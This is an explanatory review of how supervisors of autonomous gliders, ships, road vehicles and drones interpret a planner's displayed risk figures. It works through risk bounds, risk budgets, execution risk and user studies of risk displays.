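# How human supervisors interpret the risk shown by autonomous vehicle planners

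## What does a planner show its human supervisor?

The planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that picks a route or a sequence of actions, whether the vehicle works under water, at sea, in the air or on roads. The supervisor is the person who gives the vehicle its goals, watches it, and can approve, change or stop its plan. Some planners estimate the chance that a plan will fail and display the estimate. This is meant to inform the supervisor's decision, but it can do so only if supervisors understand the estimate as the designers intended. Whether they do is a question for robotics and for human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

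Underwater gliders give a simple example of the decision. A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn some of that vertical movement into forward travel. Every few hours it surfaces to send data and receive instructions by satellite. The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide*, a set of June 2025 instructions for pilots of the Seaglider model, includes a sample log from a glider approaching a rising seafloor. These gliders fly without an altimeter because its noise would spoil the sound recordings they make, so the pilot has to keep them off the bottom by limiting the depth of each dive.

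In the log, the glider comes up from dive 12 about 11.5 km from the chart's 1,000 m depth line. Past that line, the bottom rises quickly to 900 m. The pilot expects the glider to reach the line when it surfaces from dive 15, at 03:00. The pilot could leave the instructions unchanged, reduce the target depth, or hold the glider at the surface. The log entry sets a new target of 800 m, which leaves 100 m above the charted bottom. Pilots following the guide keep that margin because the charts may be wrong. They also have to plan changes two dives ahead, so the new file must be on the shore computer before the glider surfaces from dive 14 at 22:00, five hours before it reaches the line.

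All of the pilot's figures are depths, distances and times. Even the margin depends on the equipment. Gliders at the Pioneer ocean observatory carry altimeters and, according to an operator in the forum thread *Pioneer Glider behavior*, usually turn 10 to 20 m above the bottom, though this varies because some pumps take longer than others to reverse the dive. If a planner proposed the next dive and printed "risk: 2%" beside it, the pilot would have several questions about this new number.

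### What supervisors do

*Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes how glider pilots check the sea conditions, the progress of the last dive and the aims of the mission before they send the next instructions. They have little time to do this, because the glider surfaces several times a day for months but stays up for only 5 to 10 minutes each time. When nobody is on duty, it follows the last instructions it received. Even so, manual piloting accounts for roughly 18% of the cost of a campaign. The planner presented in the paper chooses a new heading at every surfacing. Pilots decide beforehand which depth and steering settings it may use, so most of their supervision happens before the first automatic dive.

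Supervisors often also write the plan. Thieme and Utne, in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, point out that operators of underwater vehicles prepare the overall mission plan, which may contain errors, and then monitor the mission and change or abort it. They argue for modelling the operators and the vehicle as collaborators with a joint performance. Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots*, present a tool, still in development, to help at the planning stage. It lets an operator specify a mission, read an explanation of the resulting plan and explore alternatives.

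With several vehicles, the supervisor must also decide which one to look at. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Autonomous piloting of gliders for ocean monitoring* gives the usual case for automation, which is that as fleets grow, software takes the routine decisions and pilots keep the difficult ones. A pilot who works this way will often come to a difficult plan without having followed the vehicle up to that point, so a risk display has to direct attention as well as inform a choice. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 participants monitor a ground vehicle and a drone through visual signals, touch signals or both. They measured hazard awareness and workload, which are relevant to whether a supervisor notices trouble in time but don't show how the same person would interpret a forecast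 of failure.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which sets out the duties of people who supervise autonomous cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument, and IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives January 2032 as the expected start of a binding version. Under the code, a navigation system should not use a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. Crew and remote operators should be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. Where one workstation handles alerts from several ships, operators should be able to sort the alerts by ship and pass some to a colleague.

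Operators have less time when supervising collision avoidance than when approving a voyage plan, because the ship may be about to turn. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a small study of collision-avoidance supervision with five operators in a remote operations centre. Between the alert and any override, they could see a wide camera view, a map and the system's proposed fallback manoeuvre.

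An autonomous road vehicle's human backup can be a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take the wheel, or a remote assistant, who works from an office and mostly answers questions. In a March 2026 report, US Senator Markey's office describes remote assistants giving approvals or clarifications when a driving system meets a confusing situation, and calls for much stricter safeguards where no safety driver is present. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the office that its specialists do not operate the truck and only add context when it sends a request. Tesla uses both in-car drivers and remote operators, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*.

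The remote assistant has less authority than a glider pilot or a ship's master. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo's robotaxis can reject suggestions from remote staff. Each assistant also covers many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio works when few cars need help at once, but many needed it during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, and Thubron writes that the requests overwhelmed the system. Findings about safety drivers, who see the road for themselves, should therefore be applied to remote staff with care.

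### Risk, uncertainty and confidence

In engineering, risk combines the probability of a bad event with its severity. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that the US military and NASA use, in which an assessor rates probability and severity separately and then looks up the risk level in a grid. Some planners instead multiply the two to get an expected loss. Either way, the probability alone does not determine the risk. A 2% chance that an underwater glider surfaces a kilometre off course is a much smaller risk than a 2% chance that it is lost.

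Uncertainty about the world is the range of things that might happen, harmful or not. The simulator built by Darvariu and colleagues, for example, adds random errors to the forecast of water currents and to the glider's motion, then runs the same dive many times to produce a cloud of points where the glider might surface. A wide cloud is harmless over deep, empty water, but even a tight cloud is a good reason to change the plan if it lies beside a wind turbine. The width of the cloud is also partly a design choice. When the researchers tuned the simulator against past dives, they penalised widely scattered predictions because the tuning otherwise tended to favour clouds too diffuse to be useful for planning. The edge of the cloud is therefore not a reliable limit on where the glider could surface.

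The remaining quantity, confidence, is how likely the system's advice or detection is to be right. A planner can have high confidence that one route is better than another when both are dangerous, or little confidence in a choice between two safe ones. Confidence figures are easy to misread because they often run from 0 to 1, as probabilities do. Guidance from IOP (2026), a glider group at the University of Washington, describes a bottom-detection routine for Seagliders that do use an altimeter. The routine fits a straight line to a series of echoes, and by default the fit must exceed an R² of 0.8. R² measures how closely the echoes follow the line. A value of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the seabed is there, and it does not directly indicate the chance of hitting it.

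### The kinds of display

The simplest display is a single probability. Many planners for underwater vehicles use one internally. MIT News describes vehicles that operators program to take only paths where the chance of collision stays within an acceptable level. That level is the risk bound, the highest probability of failure that a plan may have. A screen might show either the bound or the planner's estimate for the current plan, and the two can differ a good deal, as when a plan that passes a 5% bound has an estimated risk of 1%. Without a label, a supervisor cannot tell which one the screen shows.

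Categories such as "low" and "high" are quicker to read, but they hide how the designer combined probability with severity. In the military grid that Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, a frequent event with negligible consequences rates as "Medium", and so does an improbable event with catastrophic ones. A supervisor might reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second, but the display would show the same word for both. Some official categories have no threshold. The IMO, for example, defines intolerable risk as a level that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which leaves the display's designer to decide where it begins.

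Colour on a map or radar picture also shows where the risk is. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) designed radar displays for supervising automatic collision avoidance and refined them with two experienced navigators. They wanted the displays to be transparent, meaning that the supervisor can see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The simplest version draws the ship's planned track for the next three six-minute steps and states that the ship intends to give way. A fuller version colours one nearby ship red and another orange. Red marks the ship on a collision course, meaning that it is predicted to pass closer than the permitted minimum. Orange marks a ship that matters for the avoiding manoeuvre. Neither colour stands for a probability, so orange does not mean "half as likely to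 hit us as red".

A planner can show a confidence value beside its recommendation. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) built a simple simulated collision-avoidance task with a decision aid that was highly reliable but imperfect. On some trials, they showed a single confidence measure next to the aid's advice, based on the trial's actual difficulty. A supervisor can use such a value to decide when to check the advice more closely, but it doesn't measure how bad a collision would be.

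Some interfaces show different kinds of quantities together. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), 16 university staff and students supervised a remote robot using an interface that showed three numerical scores and played a warning sound whenever one rose. The scores covered radiation, which is a hazard, and laser noise, which concerns the quality of the robot's sensing. Supervisors could not tell from the sound alone whether the new level was dangerous.

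A planner can show a running total of risk over a whole mission. Schnitzler et al. (2024) compute the best routes for every level of cumulative hazard that an operator might tolerate, and apply the method to a drone that has to avoid storms while crossing the Atlantic from Dakar to Natal in Brazil. Their total adds up exposure along the route and need not be a probability. Other planners treat the risk bound as a budget and can show how much of it the plan has already assigned to completed steps. The remainder is the risk the plan is still allowed to take, but on a screen it could look identical to a forecast of how dangerous the rest of the trip will be.

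### When a reading is correct

A supervisor interprets a risk figure correctly when they know which event it refers to, what period it covers and what assumptions it depends on, and can use it to decide what to do. The example of the pilot and the dive with a 2% risk illustrates each part of this definition.

A displayed risk of 2% could refer to touching the bottom, which a glider could survive, or to losing the vehicle. It could also cover either this dive or the whole mission. If 2% is the risk of one dive, ten such dives carry a risk of about 18%, provided the dives are independent. A pilot who thought the figure covered all ten would underestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

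Assumptions are harder to see because they rarely fit on a screen. Darvariu and colleagues treat the depth of the seabed as known, which is reasonable for finding fast routes. A collision probability based on the same assumption would leave out the hazard that the Seaglider pilots' 100 m margin guards against, so cutting the margin because the displayed risk was low would be a serious mistake. Risk figures also often omit human error. Thieme and Utne found that existing risk analyses of autonomous marine systems focus mainly on technical faults, and a figure from such an analysis does not include the risk of a badly written mission plan. A risk figure may also rest on the assumption that the vehicle receives its instructions, but in early trials of the system that Darvariu and colleagues built, about one transfer in nine failed.

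Whether a supervisor can act on the figure depends as much on when it arrives as on whether they understand it. In the sample log, a warning after 22:00 would have come too late to change the dive through the normal procedure. The supervisor also needs to know what would lower the figure. A shallower dive helps if the risk comes from the slope, but waiting for a new forecast may do more if the risk comes from a doubtful current forecast.

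Understanding a figure is different from trusting it. A pilot can understand exactly what 2% means and still think the estimate is poor, perhaps because the last three forecasts of the current were wrong. Hobbs and colleagues define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People who trust automation too much rely on it where it is unsuited to the job, while those who trust it too little reject a system that would have served them well.

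Supervisors must also decide whether to accept the risk. Hobbs and colleagues liken trust to a willingness to accept risk, but a study of supervisors has to distinguish the two. One pilot may believe the 2% figure and still refuse the dive because the glider holds a month of recordings that nobody has copied. Another may doubt the figure but approve the dive because the data from the slope are worth losing a glider. Hobbs and colleagues also note that very busy operators are likely to rely on an automated assistant even when they do not trust it. An experimenter who records only whether supervisors press "approve" or "reject" cannot tell a misreading from a considered refusal, and so also has to ask what they thought the number meant and whether they believed it.

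## How does a planner calculate used and remaining risk?

A planner calculates the risk of a glider's next dive, displayed for example as "risk: 2%", from a rough estimate of the glider's position. It represents this estimate as a probability distribution, which describes how likely the glider is to be in each place. Darvariu and colleagues simulated a similar spread as a cloud of surfacing points.

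### From position to probability of collision

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) presents p-Sulu, a planner that extends the calculation from a single position to a whole mission. The paper's main example is a small automated aircraft that takes passengers from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts while avoiding no-fly zones. The planner divides the flight into time steps and treats the position at each step as a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Wind adds a new random error at every step, so the curve widens as the flight goes on.

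In the simulated flights, the steps are one minute apart and each adds an error with a standard deviation of 100 m. An aircraft that starts from a known position and makes no corrections has a standard deviation of 100 m after one minute and 200 m after four, because the variances of independent errors add. Suppose the planned path runs 258 m from the straight edge of a no-fly zone. After one minute, that distance is 2.58 standard deviations, and the aircraft has a 0.5% chance of being past the edge. After four minutes, the same distance is 1.29 standard deviations, and the chance is about 10%. To keep the chance at 0.5%, the path would have to run 515 m from the edge.

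The planner does this calculation in reverse. It starts from a permitted probability for each step and works out the safety margin:

margin = σ × z(δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation in the direction of the obstacle, δ is the permitted probability, and z(δ) is the number of standard deviations beyond which a share δ of the bell curve lies. The planner can also assume that the vehicle will steer back towards its path after each disturbance. σ then grows more slowly, so the margins can be narrower.

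Moving obstacles have uncertain positions too. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023) plan routes for a wheeled robot among pedestrians. They represent the robot as two discs and predict a spread of positions for each pedestrian. They draw a circle around each disc's planned position, whose radius is the sum of the disc's and the pedestrian's radii, 0.625 m in total. The share of the pedestrian's spread that falls inside the circle is the probability of collision at that moment.

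### One bound for a whole mission

A supervisor who approves a mission needs a limit on the risk of all its steps together. A chance constraint provides one. If D is the risk bound, the constraint is:

Pr(no failure at any step) ≥ 1 − D

The user decides what counts as a failure. In one of the simulated flights, p-Sulu had to satisfy three chance constraints, with at most a 10% chance of missing the assigned runways, a 10% chance of missing two areas where whales are often seen, and a 0.01% chance of entering a no-fly zone. Fang's planner for underwater surveys, described in *Mission-level planning with constraints on risk*, likewise limits both the probability of breakdowns, such as striking the sea floor, and the probability of reaching sampling sites outside their time windows.

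Checking a chance constraint exactly is hard, because the planner would have to work out the probability of every combination of positions across all the steps. Boole's inequality avoids this. It says that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

Pr(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ Pr(A₁) + Pr(A₂) + … + Pr(Aₙ)

The sum can be too high, because it counts a case twice if two steps fail in it, but it cannot be too low. Therefore, if a planner gives each step its own limit δ and the limits add up to no more than D, the whole mission is certain to satisfy the bound. Ono and colleagues call this risk allocation. The bound becomes a budget divided among the steps, and each step's δ sets its safety margin through the formula above.

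The simplest allocation gives every step the same share of the risk budget, but that wastes much of it. Ono and colleagues explain why with the example of a racing driver who wants the fastest lap with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting the wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes the risk at the corner. p-Sulu searches for the allocation that minimizes a chosen quantity, such as fuel or time.

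One test compared optimised and equal allocations of risk for a simulated vehicle, using a 1% bound and a single obstacle in 100 random positions. When the planner optimised the allocation, the vehicle's average probability of failure was 0.96%. With equal shares it was about 0.02%, but the routes were less efficient. The equal-share calculation was faster, taking less than half a second compared with 55 seconds for the optimised version. The test also included a method that replaces the bell curve with 100 random samples. Its plans failed 12.4% of the time under the same 1% bound, so the reliability of a bound shown on a screen depends on the method that enforces it.

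Changing the risk bound can change the route abruptly. In a simulated room, p-Sulu sent a vehicle through a narrow gap with a bound of 10%, but around the far side of the obstacle with a bound of 1%, so a supervisor choosing between these bounds is in effect choosing a route. The detour roughly tripled the plan's cost, from 1.21 to 3.64. Tightening the bound again to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84, because the vehicle was already on the safer side and only its margin needed adjusting.

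### Ten legs under a 5% bound

Suppose an underwater vehicle must complete ten legs, each with a 0.5% chance of losing the vehicle, and the mission's risk bound is 5%. The legs are independent, so completing one safely doesn't change the risk of the next. The planner allocates a risk of 0.5% to each leg, which uses the whole 5%.

The actual chance of loss is 4.89%, slightly lower than 5%. The vehicle has to survive all ten legs to finish, and the chance of that is 0.995¹⁰, or 95.11%. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) compounds the failure probabilities of successive actions in the same way, and averages the result over the different courses a mission might take. The 5% figure is 0.11 percentage points too high because it comes from Boole's inequality, which counts a vehicle as lost twice if it would have failed on two legs.

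Suppose the vehicle completes five legs safely. The used risk is five times 0.5%, or 2.5%, so the remaining budget is also 2.5%. The forecast risk is the chance of losing the vehicle on the five legs still to come, which is 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.48%. The remaining budget and the forecast risk are almost equal, and a designer could reasonably label either "remaining risk".

The forecast risk and the remaining budget start to differ as soon as the plan or the conditions change. If the planner finds a safer route for the last five legs, with a risk of about 0.2% on each, the forecast falls to 1%. The remaining budget stays at 2.5%, because the vehicle has already taken the risk of the first five legs and the bound has not changed. If the weather worsens instead and each remaining leg carries a risk of about 0.8%, the forecast rises to 4%, but the remaining budget is still 2.5%.

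| Point in the mission | Used risk | Remaining budget | Forecast risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first leg | 0% | 5% | 4.89% |
| After five safe legs | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.48% |
| After replanning on a safer route | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| After worse weather on the old route | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4% |

A supervisor who reads the remaining budget as a forecast will misjudge the risk in both of the last two cases. On the safer route, they overestimate the danger by a factor of 2.5 and may recall the vehicle unnecessarily. In the bad weather, they see an unchanged 2.5% and may let the mission continue even though the planner's own estimate has exceeded the limit. Labels such as "risk still permitted" for the budget and "estimated risk of the remaining legs" for the forecast would at least tell supervisors what each figure means, though they may still be unable to add the figures in their heads.

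Real legs are rarely fully independent. If one vehicle in 200 has a hidden crack that would sink it on any leg, and nothing else can go wrong, then each leg, seen from the start, has a 0.5% chance of being unsurvivable, and the ten chances add up to 5%. But a cracked vehicle sinks on the first leg, so the risk of the whole mission is only 0.5%. After one safe leg, the forecast risk is zero, while the remaining budget is 4.5%. Ono and colleagues give this as the worst case for their method, in which ten identical constraints make nine-tenths of the bound excess caution.

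A planner can also use safe legs to update its estimate of the risk of later legs, though the estimate usually changes very little. Suppose every leg has the same risk, either 0.1% or 0.9%, and the planner considers both equally likely, for an average of 0.5%. After five safe legs, the lower value is slightly more likely, and the average falls to 0.49%. When risks are this small, the estimate changes much only after many more safe legs.

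### The bound after survival

Subtracting the used risk from the bound is simple, but slightly stricter than the original bound requires. If 1,000 vehicles start the ten-leg mission, a 5% bound permits 50 losses. The budget allows 25 of them on the first five legs, which leaves 975 vehicles and 25 permitted losses. The permitted risk for each surviving vehicle is therefore 25 in 975, or 2.56%, compared with the 2.5% given by subtraction.

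The general formula comes from the same reasoning. Let r be the used risk and q the risk of the rest of the mission for a vehicle that has survived so far. The vehicle can fail in the first part, with probability r, or survive it and fail later, with probability (1 − r)q. The total has to stay within the bound:

r + (1 − r)q ≤ D

Solving for q gives the updated bound:

q ≤ (D − r)/(1 − r)

With D = 5% and r = 2.5%, the formula gives a remaining risk of 2.56%, almost the same as the 2.5% from plain subtraction. The difference matters more at higher risks. On a mission with a 50% bound and a used risk of 40%, the formula permits 16.7%, compared with 10% from subtraction.

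The planning literature calls q the execution risk of the rest of the mission. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derives it for vehicles that cannot observe their own state exactly. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) calculates it step by step, adding the risk of the next action to the execution risk after each safe outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. When there is only one safe outcome, its probability is 1 − r and the formula above follows. When there are several, the updated bound applies to their average risk. A planner may then accept a higher risk after one outcome if it takes a lower risk after another, so the permitted risk can jump when the vehicle learns which outcome occurred. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives the same factor of 1 − r in a planner for road vehicles.

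A planner that gives the vehicle a fresh risk bound every time it replans can exceed the overall limit. *Safe Non-conservative Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Baker, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the autonomous trucking company isee, gives the example of a car that has to take two sharp curves with at most a 10% chance of crashing overall. Each curve carries a 10% chance of a crash at high speed and none at 70 mph. The planner uses the whole 10% on the first curve and plans to slow down for the second. If the car survives the first curve and the planner resets the bound to 10%, the car takes the second curve fast as well. The overall chance of a crash is then 10% plus 10% of the remaining 90%, or 19%. With the update, the bound after the first curve would have been (10% − 10%)/(1 − 10%), which is zero, and the car would have slowed down.

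The 10% bound applies to the whole drive, and it holds only if the planner counts the risk from the first curve as used, even though no harm resulted. The driver might correctly object that the second curve is no more dangerous than the first, which they had already accepted, but the bound covers both curves together. Someone with the authority can still decide halfway that reaching the destination is worth more risk. That would be a new decision with a new bound, and getting through the first curve safely is not a reason to make it.

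### Budgets that can grow

The method in isee's application, which the company also ran on an autonomous yard truck, tracks how much of a risk budget remains. Before each action, the planner estimates the action's risk and checks whether the truck could still make an emergency stop within the remaining budget. If so, the truck carries out the action and the planner subtracts its risk from the budget. Otherwise, the truck stops. When the remaining budget falls below a threshold, the system can alert a human operator that the truck needs to come out of service or is close to its limit.

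The planner can also add a small amount to the budget at every time step. Baker and colleagues write the resulting limit on the probability of a collision over T steps as:

ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is the initial budget and δ is now the amount added at each step. If a truck starts with 0.1% and receives 0.001% a minute, it may take a total risk of 0.2% over 100 minutes. This suits a vehicle that works indefinitely, because a fixed budget would eventually run out. The planner can also carry unused budget from one destination to the next, so the truck can drive faster or take more left turns later.

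These additions make the remaining budget harder to interpret. A parked truck uses none of its budget but still receives its increment, so its remaining budget rises even though the yard is no safer. The subtractions are also larger than the risk of the action itself, because each includes the chance of a collision during an emergency stop that the truck may never have to make. The remaining budget can therefore be low after a careful shift in a crowded yard, even if the stretch ahead is empty. An alert based only on the remaining budget shows the operator how much more risk the truck is allowed to take. To decide whether to intervene, the operator also needs a forecast for the next few minutes.

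A fixed budget also doesn't account for a mission's value. Ayton and Williams imagine a vehicle collecting samples in the ocean of Europa, a moon of Jupiter. A low bound on risk keeps the vehicle away from every obstacle, even if the best samples are beside one. A high bound lets it go close to obstacles for samples that are barely better than those in open water. Ayton and Williams replace the single bound with a risk bounding function, which sets the maximum probability of failure allowed for each level of expected reward.

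The function that sets the permitted risk must satisfy two conditions. More expected reward must never lower the permitted risk, and each additional unit of reward must raise it by no more than the previous unit did. For example, a team might permit a 2% risk for 10 expected samples, 3% for 20 and 3.5% for 30. A plan with a 2.8% risk would be acceptable if it were expected to collect 20 samples, but not if it were expected to collect 10. Ayton, Williams and Camilli (2019), in *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*, applied such a function to a vehicle that changes its survey as measurements come in. They tested it with real sea-floor depths and simulated measurements. The vehicle took dangerous actions only where the expected reward justified them, and its failure rate stayed within the permitted limits in repeated simulations.

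A supervisor may therefore see two plans marked "within bound" that have quite different bounds. The permitted risk also depends on someone's estimate of what a sample is worth. A scientist who doubles the value of a measurement may raise the permitted chance of losing the vehicle without changing any risk setting. The reward is only an expectation, so a vehicle can take the extra risk, reach the site and find nothing.

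### Why the bound can be far above the estimate

Planners differ in how close the actual risk of their plans comes to the bound. p-Sulu's plans come close because it searches for the optimal plan, and optimal plans tend to use as much risk as the bound allows. On a course with two waypoints and several obstacles, its plans had failure probabilities of 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095% under bounds of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. A supervisor who read any of these bounds as an estimate of the actual risk would be nearly right.

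Mustafa and colleagues found a much wider gap. In 100 simulated runs among six pedestrians, a planner with a 5% bound never exceeded a collision probability of 0.94%. The planner draws random samples of where the pedestrians might go and looks for a path that avoids every sample, with more samples for a tighter bound. Theory requires more samples than turn out to be necessary, but the planner cannot calculate the excess until it has a path to assess. Because of the extra caution, the robot came to a temporary standstill in 16% of the runs, and in 13% it left its reference path and did not return in time.

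Their remedy runs three planners side by side, with bounds of 5%, 10% and 20%, and separately estimates the risk of each proposed path. The robot follows the planner with the highest bound whose path has an estimated risk below 5%. In the same setting, the highest collision probability rose to 4.54%, the average trip fell from 18.2 to 16.1 seconds, and standstills fell to 5%. The robot usually followed the planner with the nominal 20% bound, so a supervisor whose screen displayed the active planner's bound would usually have seen "20%" for paths with an estimated risk below 5%.

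The period that the 5% covers is just as easy to misunderstand. Mustafa and colleagues apply the bound to each time step separately, and their estimate is the probability of colliding with one pedestrian at the worst step of the next four seconds, not the total for the trip. The planner looks 20 steps ahead, and 20 steps at 5% each add up to 100%, so Boole's inequality alone gives no useful limit on the total. The real total was far lower because the robot is close to a pedestrian at only a few steps. Even so, in the hardest simulations, with ten pedestrians who could change direction, the combined method had collisions in 2% of runs while the highest estimate for any step stayed below 5%.

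Baker and colleagues compared several planners at a simulated T-junction under an overall risk bound of 1%. Their risk-budget method collided in 1.0% of 1,000 trials, a more cautious planner in 0.1%, and another in 1.5%, which exceeded the bound. All of these planners would have shown a supervisor the same 1%. The budget method's close match to its bound is good evidence that the accounting works, but weaker evidence about real junctions, because the researchers drew the other vehicle's movements from the same distribution that the planner used to predict them.

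### How the choice of metric changes the plan

All the figures so far are probabilities of some failure, but a planner that uses another risk metric, such as expected loss, may choose a different path. Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, studied an autonomous surface vessel that had to follow an underwater vehicle. They planned its path with three risk metrics: expected economic loss, individual risk and the probability of a hazardous event. The choice of metric influenced the planned path in simulations and in trials with a real vessel in the Trondheimsfjord in Norway.

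Suppose a vessel can take one of two routes. One passes over shallow rocks, with a 1% chance of a scrape that would cost €1,000 to repair. The other crosses an area with kayaks, with a 0.2% chance of a collision that would do €20,000 of damage to the vessel. A planner that minimises the probability of a hazardous event chooses the kayak route. A planner that minimises expected economic loss chooses the rocks, where the expected loss is €10 rather than €40. Individual risk, which risk analysts usually define as the chance that a particular person comes to serious harm, also favours the rocks, but because a collision could injure a kayaker, which is a much better reason than the repair bill. If repairing the vessel after a kayak collision cost only €2,000, the expected loss on that route would fall to €4, and the planner that minimises economic loss would choose it too, unless the designer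 had included a cost for injuries.

In the trials by Kristensen and colleagues, the vessel's lowest-risk route depended on which of the three metrics was used, so a label as general as "lowest-risk route" is incomplete. The trials examined the vessel's decisions and don't show how a supervisor would have read the metrics.

A planner that minimizes expected cost can also give very different levels of safety on different maps, even with the same settings. Ono and colleagues compared their method with a planner that has no risk bound and instead adds a penalty for hitting an obstacle to the cost of the route. With a small penalty, the planner drove through the obstacle every time, because the shortcut lowered the cost by more than the penalty raised it. With a penalty 10 times the small one, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty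 100 times the small one, it ranged from 0.9% to 12%. A chance constraint prevents this variation, though it treats minor and severe failures alike unless the user gives each its own bound.

### What the figures leave out

Each of these calculations covers only the failures its designers modeled. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020) point out in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* that most planners count collisions with obstacles and ignore other dangers, such as sharp turns, bad terrain, low batteries and tangled tethers. They cite the 2007 rescue attempt at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, where a robot had to enter through a borehole. It failed on all four runs, for reasons that included a fault in the lowering system, a blocked borehole, sensors degraded by water and debris, and a tether that tangled and then broke. A planner that calculated only the risk of hitting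 a wall could have shown a low risk before every run.

Xiao and colleagues define risk as the probability that the robot does not finish its path, whatever the cause. They multiply the chances of surviving each danger at each point, given everything the robot has done so far. The history matters because a tether that has already gone round two corners is more likely to snag at the third. They also criticise planners that rely on Boole's inequality for ignoring this dependence and becoming too cautious. p-Sulu's results show that the loss from this caution can be small when the only danger is a few separate obstacles. The criticism is stronger for a long mission where one cause, such as a worn tether, affects every step.

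A planner's risk figures do not include faults missing from its model. Suppose each of the ten legs also carries a 0.3% chance of a pump failure that would lose the vehicle, and the model omits the pump. The real risk of the mission is then 7.7%, but the planner still calculates 4.89% and approves the plan under the 5% bound. After five safe legs, it forecasts a 2.48% risk for the remaining legs when the true figure is 3.9%. The planner has also subtracted less risk than the vehicle has taken, so its figures for used risk and remaining budget are wrong too.

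Some omissions come from how a designer defines failure or simplifies motion. isee's method does not count a collision as a failure if the truck is stationary at the time, even if the truck had braked hard before being struck from behind. p-Sulu checks positions only at its time steps, and one of its published paths appears to cut across an obstacle between two of them. At its top speed of 250 m/s, the aircraft travels 15 km in a one-minute step. Ono and colleagues note that tighter constraints can correct the problem of paths crossing obstacles between steps.

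Very low risk figures deserve the most suspicion because they depend on the far edge of the bell curve, where few observations exist to check it. If the real standard deviation of the position is 20% larger than the planner assumes, a plan with a calculated risk of 1% has a real risk of about 2.6%. A plan with a calculated risk of 0.001%, the limit that Ono and colleagues suggest for their air passengers, has a real risk of about 0.019%, or 19 times the calculated figure.

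## Do people understand risk that adds up over a mission?

A planner can track used risk, remaining budget and forecast risk exactly, but supervisors have to interpret the figures they see. No experiment appears to have tested how working supervisors interpret an indicator of cumulative or remaining risk. The evidence comes from experiments with related displays and from research on how the public judges small risks taken repeatedly.

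### The closest tests with drones and robots

The closest test comes from *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024), in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones over a wildfire. In half of the trials, an automated assistant displayed a "mission risk" score from 0 to 100, which was green below 50, yellow from 50 to 79 and red from 80. A small line graph showed how the score had changed over the last four minutes. When the score reached 50, the assistant also recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base.

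Pilots were much more likely to act when they had the assistant. In one scenario, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. Two of the ten pilots responded without the assistant, and all ten did with it. In the other scenario, visibility fell for all four drones. With the assistant, the number of pilots who responded rose from five to ten, and their average response time fell from 67 to 34 seconds. The pilots' ratings of workload, awareness and trust after each trial hardly changed.

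These results don't show whether the pilots understood the score, and Dulchinos and colleagues did not ask them what they thought it meant. The score came with a chat message and, at 50 or above, a recommended action already selected on the screen, so a pilot could respond correctly without looking at the number. The researchers scripted the scores in advance and defined mission success as no injuries, no lost drones, completion on time and an acceptable workload. A score of 60 therefore did not mean a 60% chance of any particular event. The score described the current situation and could go down again, so it was not a running total.

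*An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, by O'Brien and Arkin, came closer to testing whether people can combine risks. Its 41 participants (average age 24) decided whether to send a robot on a dangerous mission or leave the job to a human team. To succeed, the robot had to finish in time and stop close enough to its goal. Every participant could look at a separate probability graph for each requirement, and three of the four groups could also see a summary of the mission's overall chance of success.

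In the scenarios where success was certain or impossible, participants with a summary made 3 wrong decisions out of 96, while those without one made 5 out of 27. O'Brien and Arkin suggest that the group without a summary either misread the graphs or combined them badly. This result supports giving supervisors the total, though these scenarios required little arithmetic because the chances were 0% or 100%. When the robot had a 30% chance of success, 16 of the 32 people with a summary launched it, as did 7 of the 9 without one. They may have misunderstood the figure or thought that sending people was worse. The summary appeared only before launch, so participants never had to interpret a total that changed during the mission.

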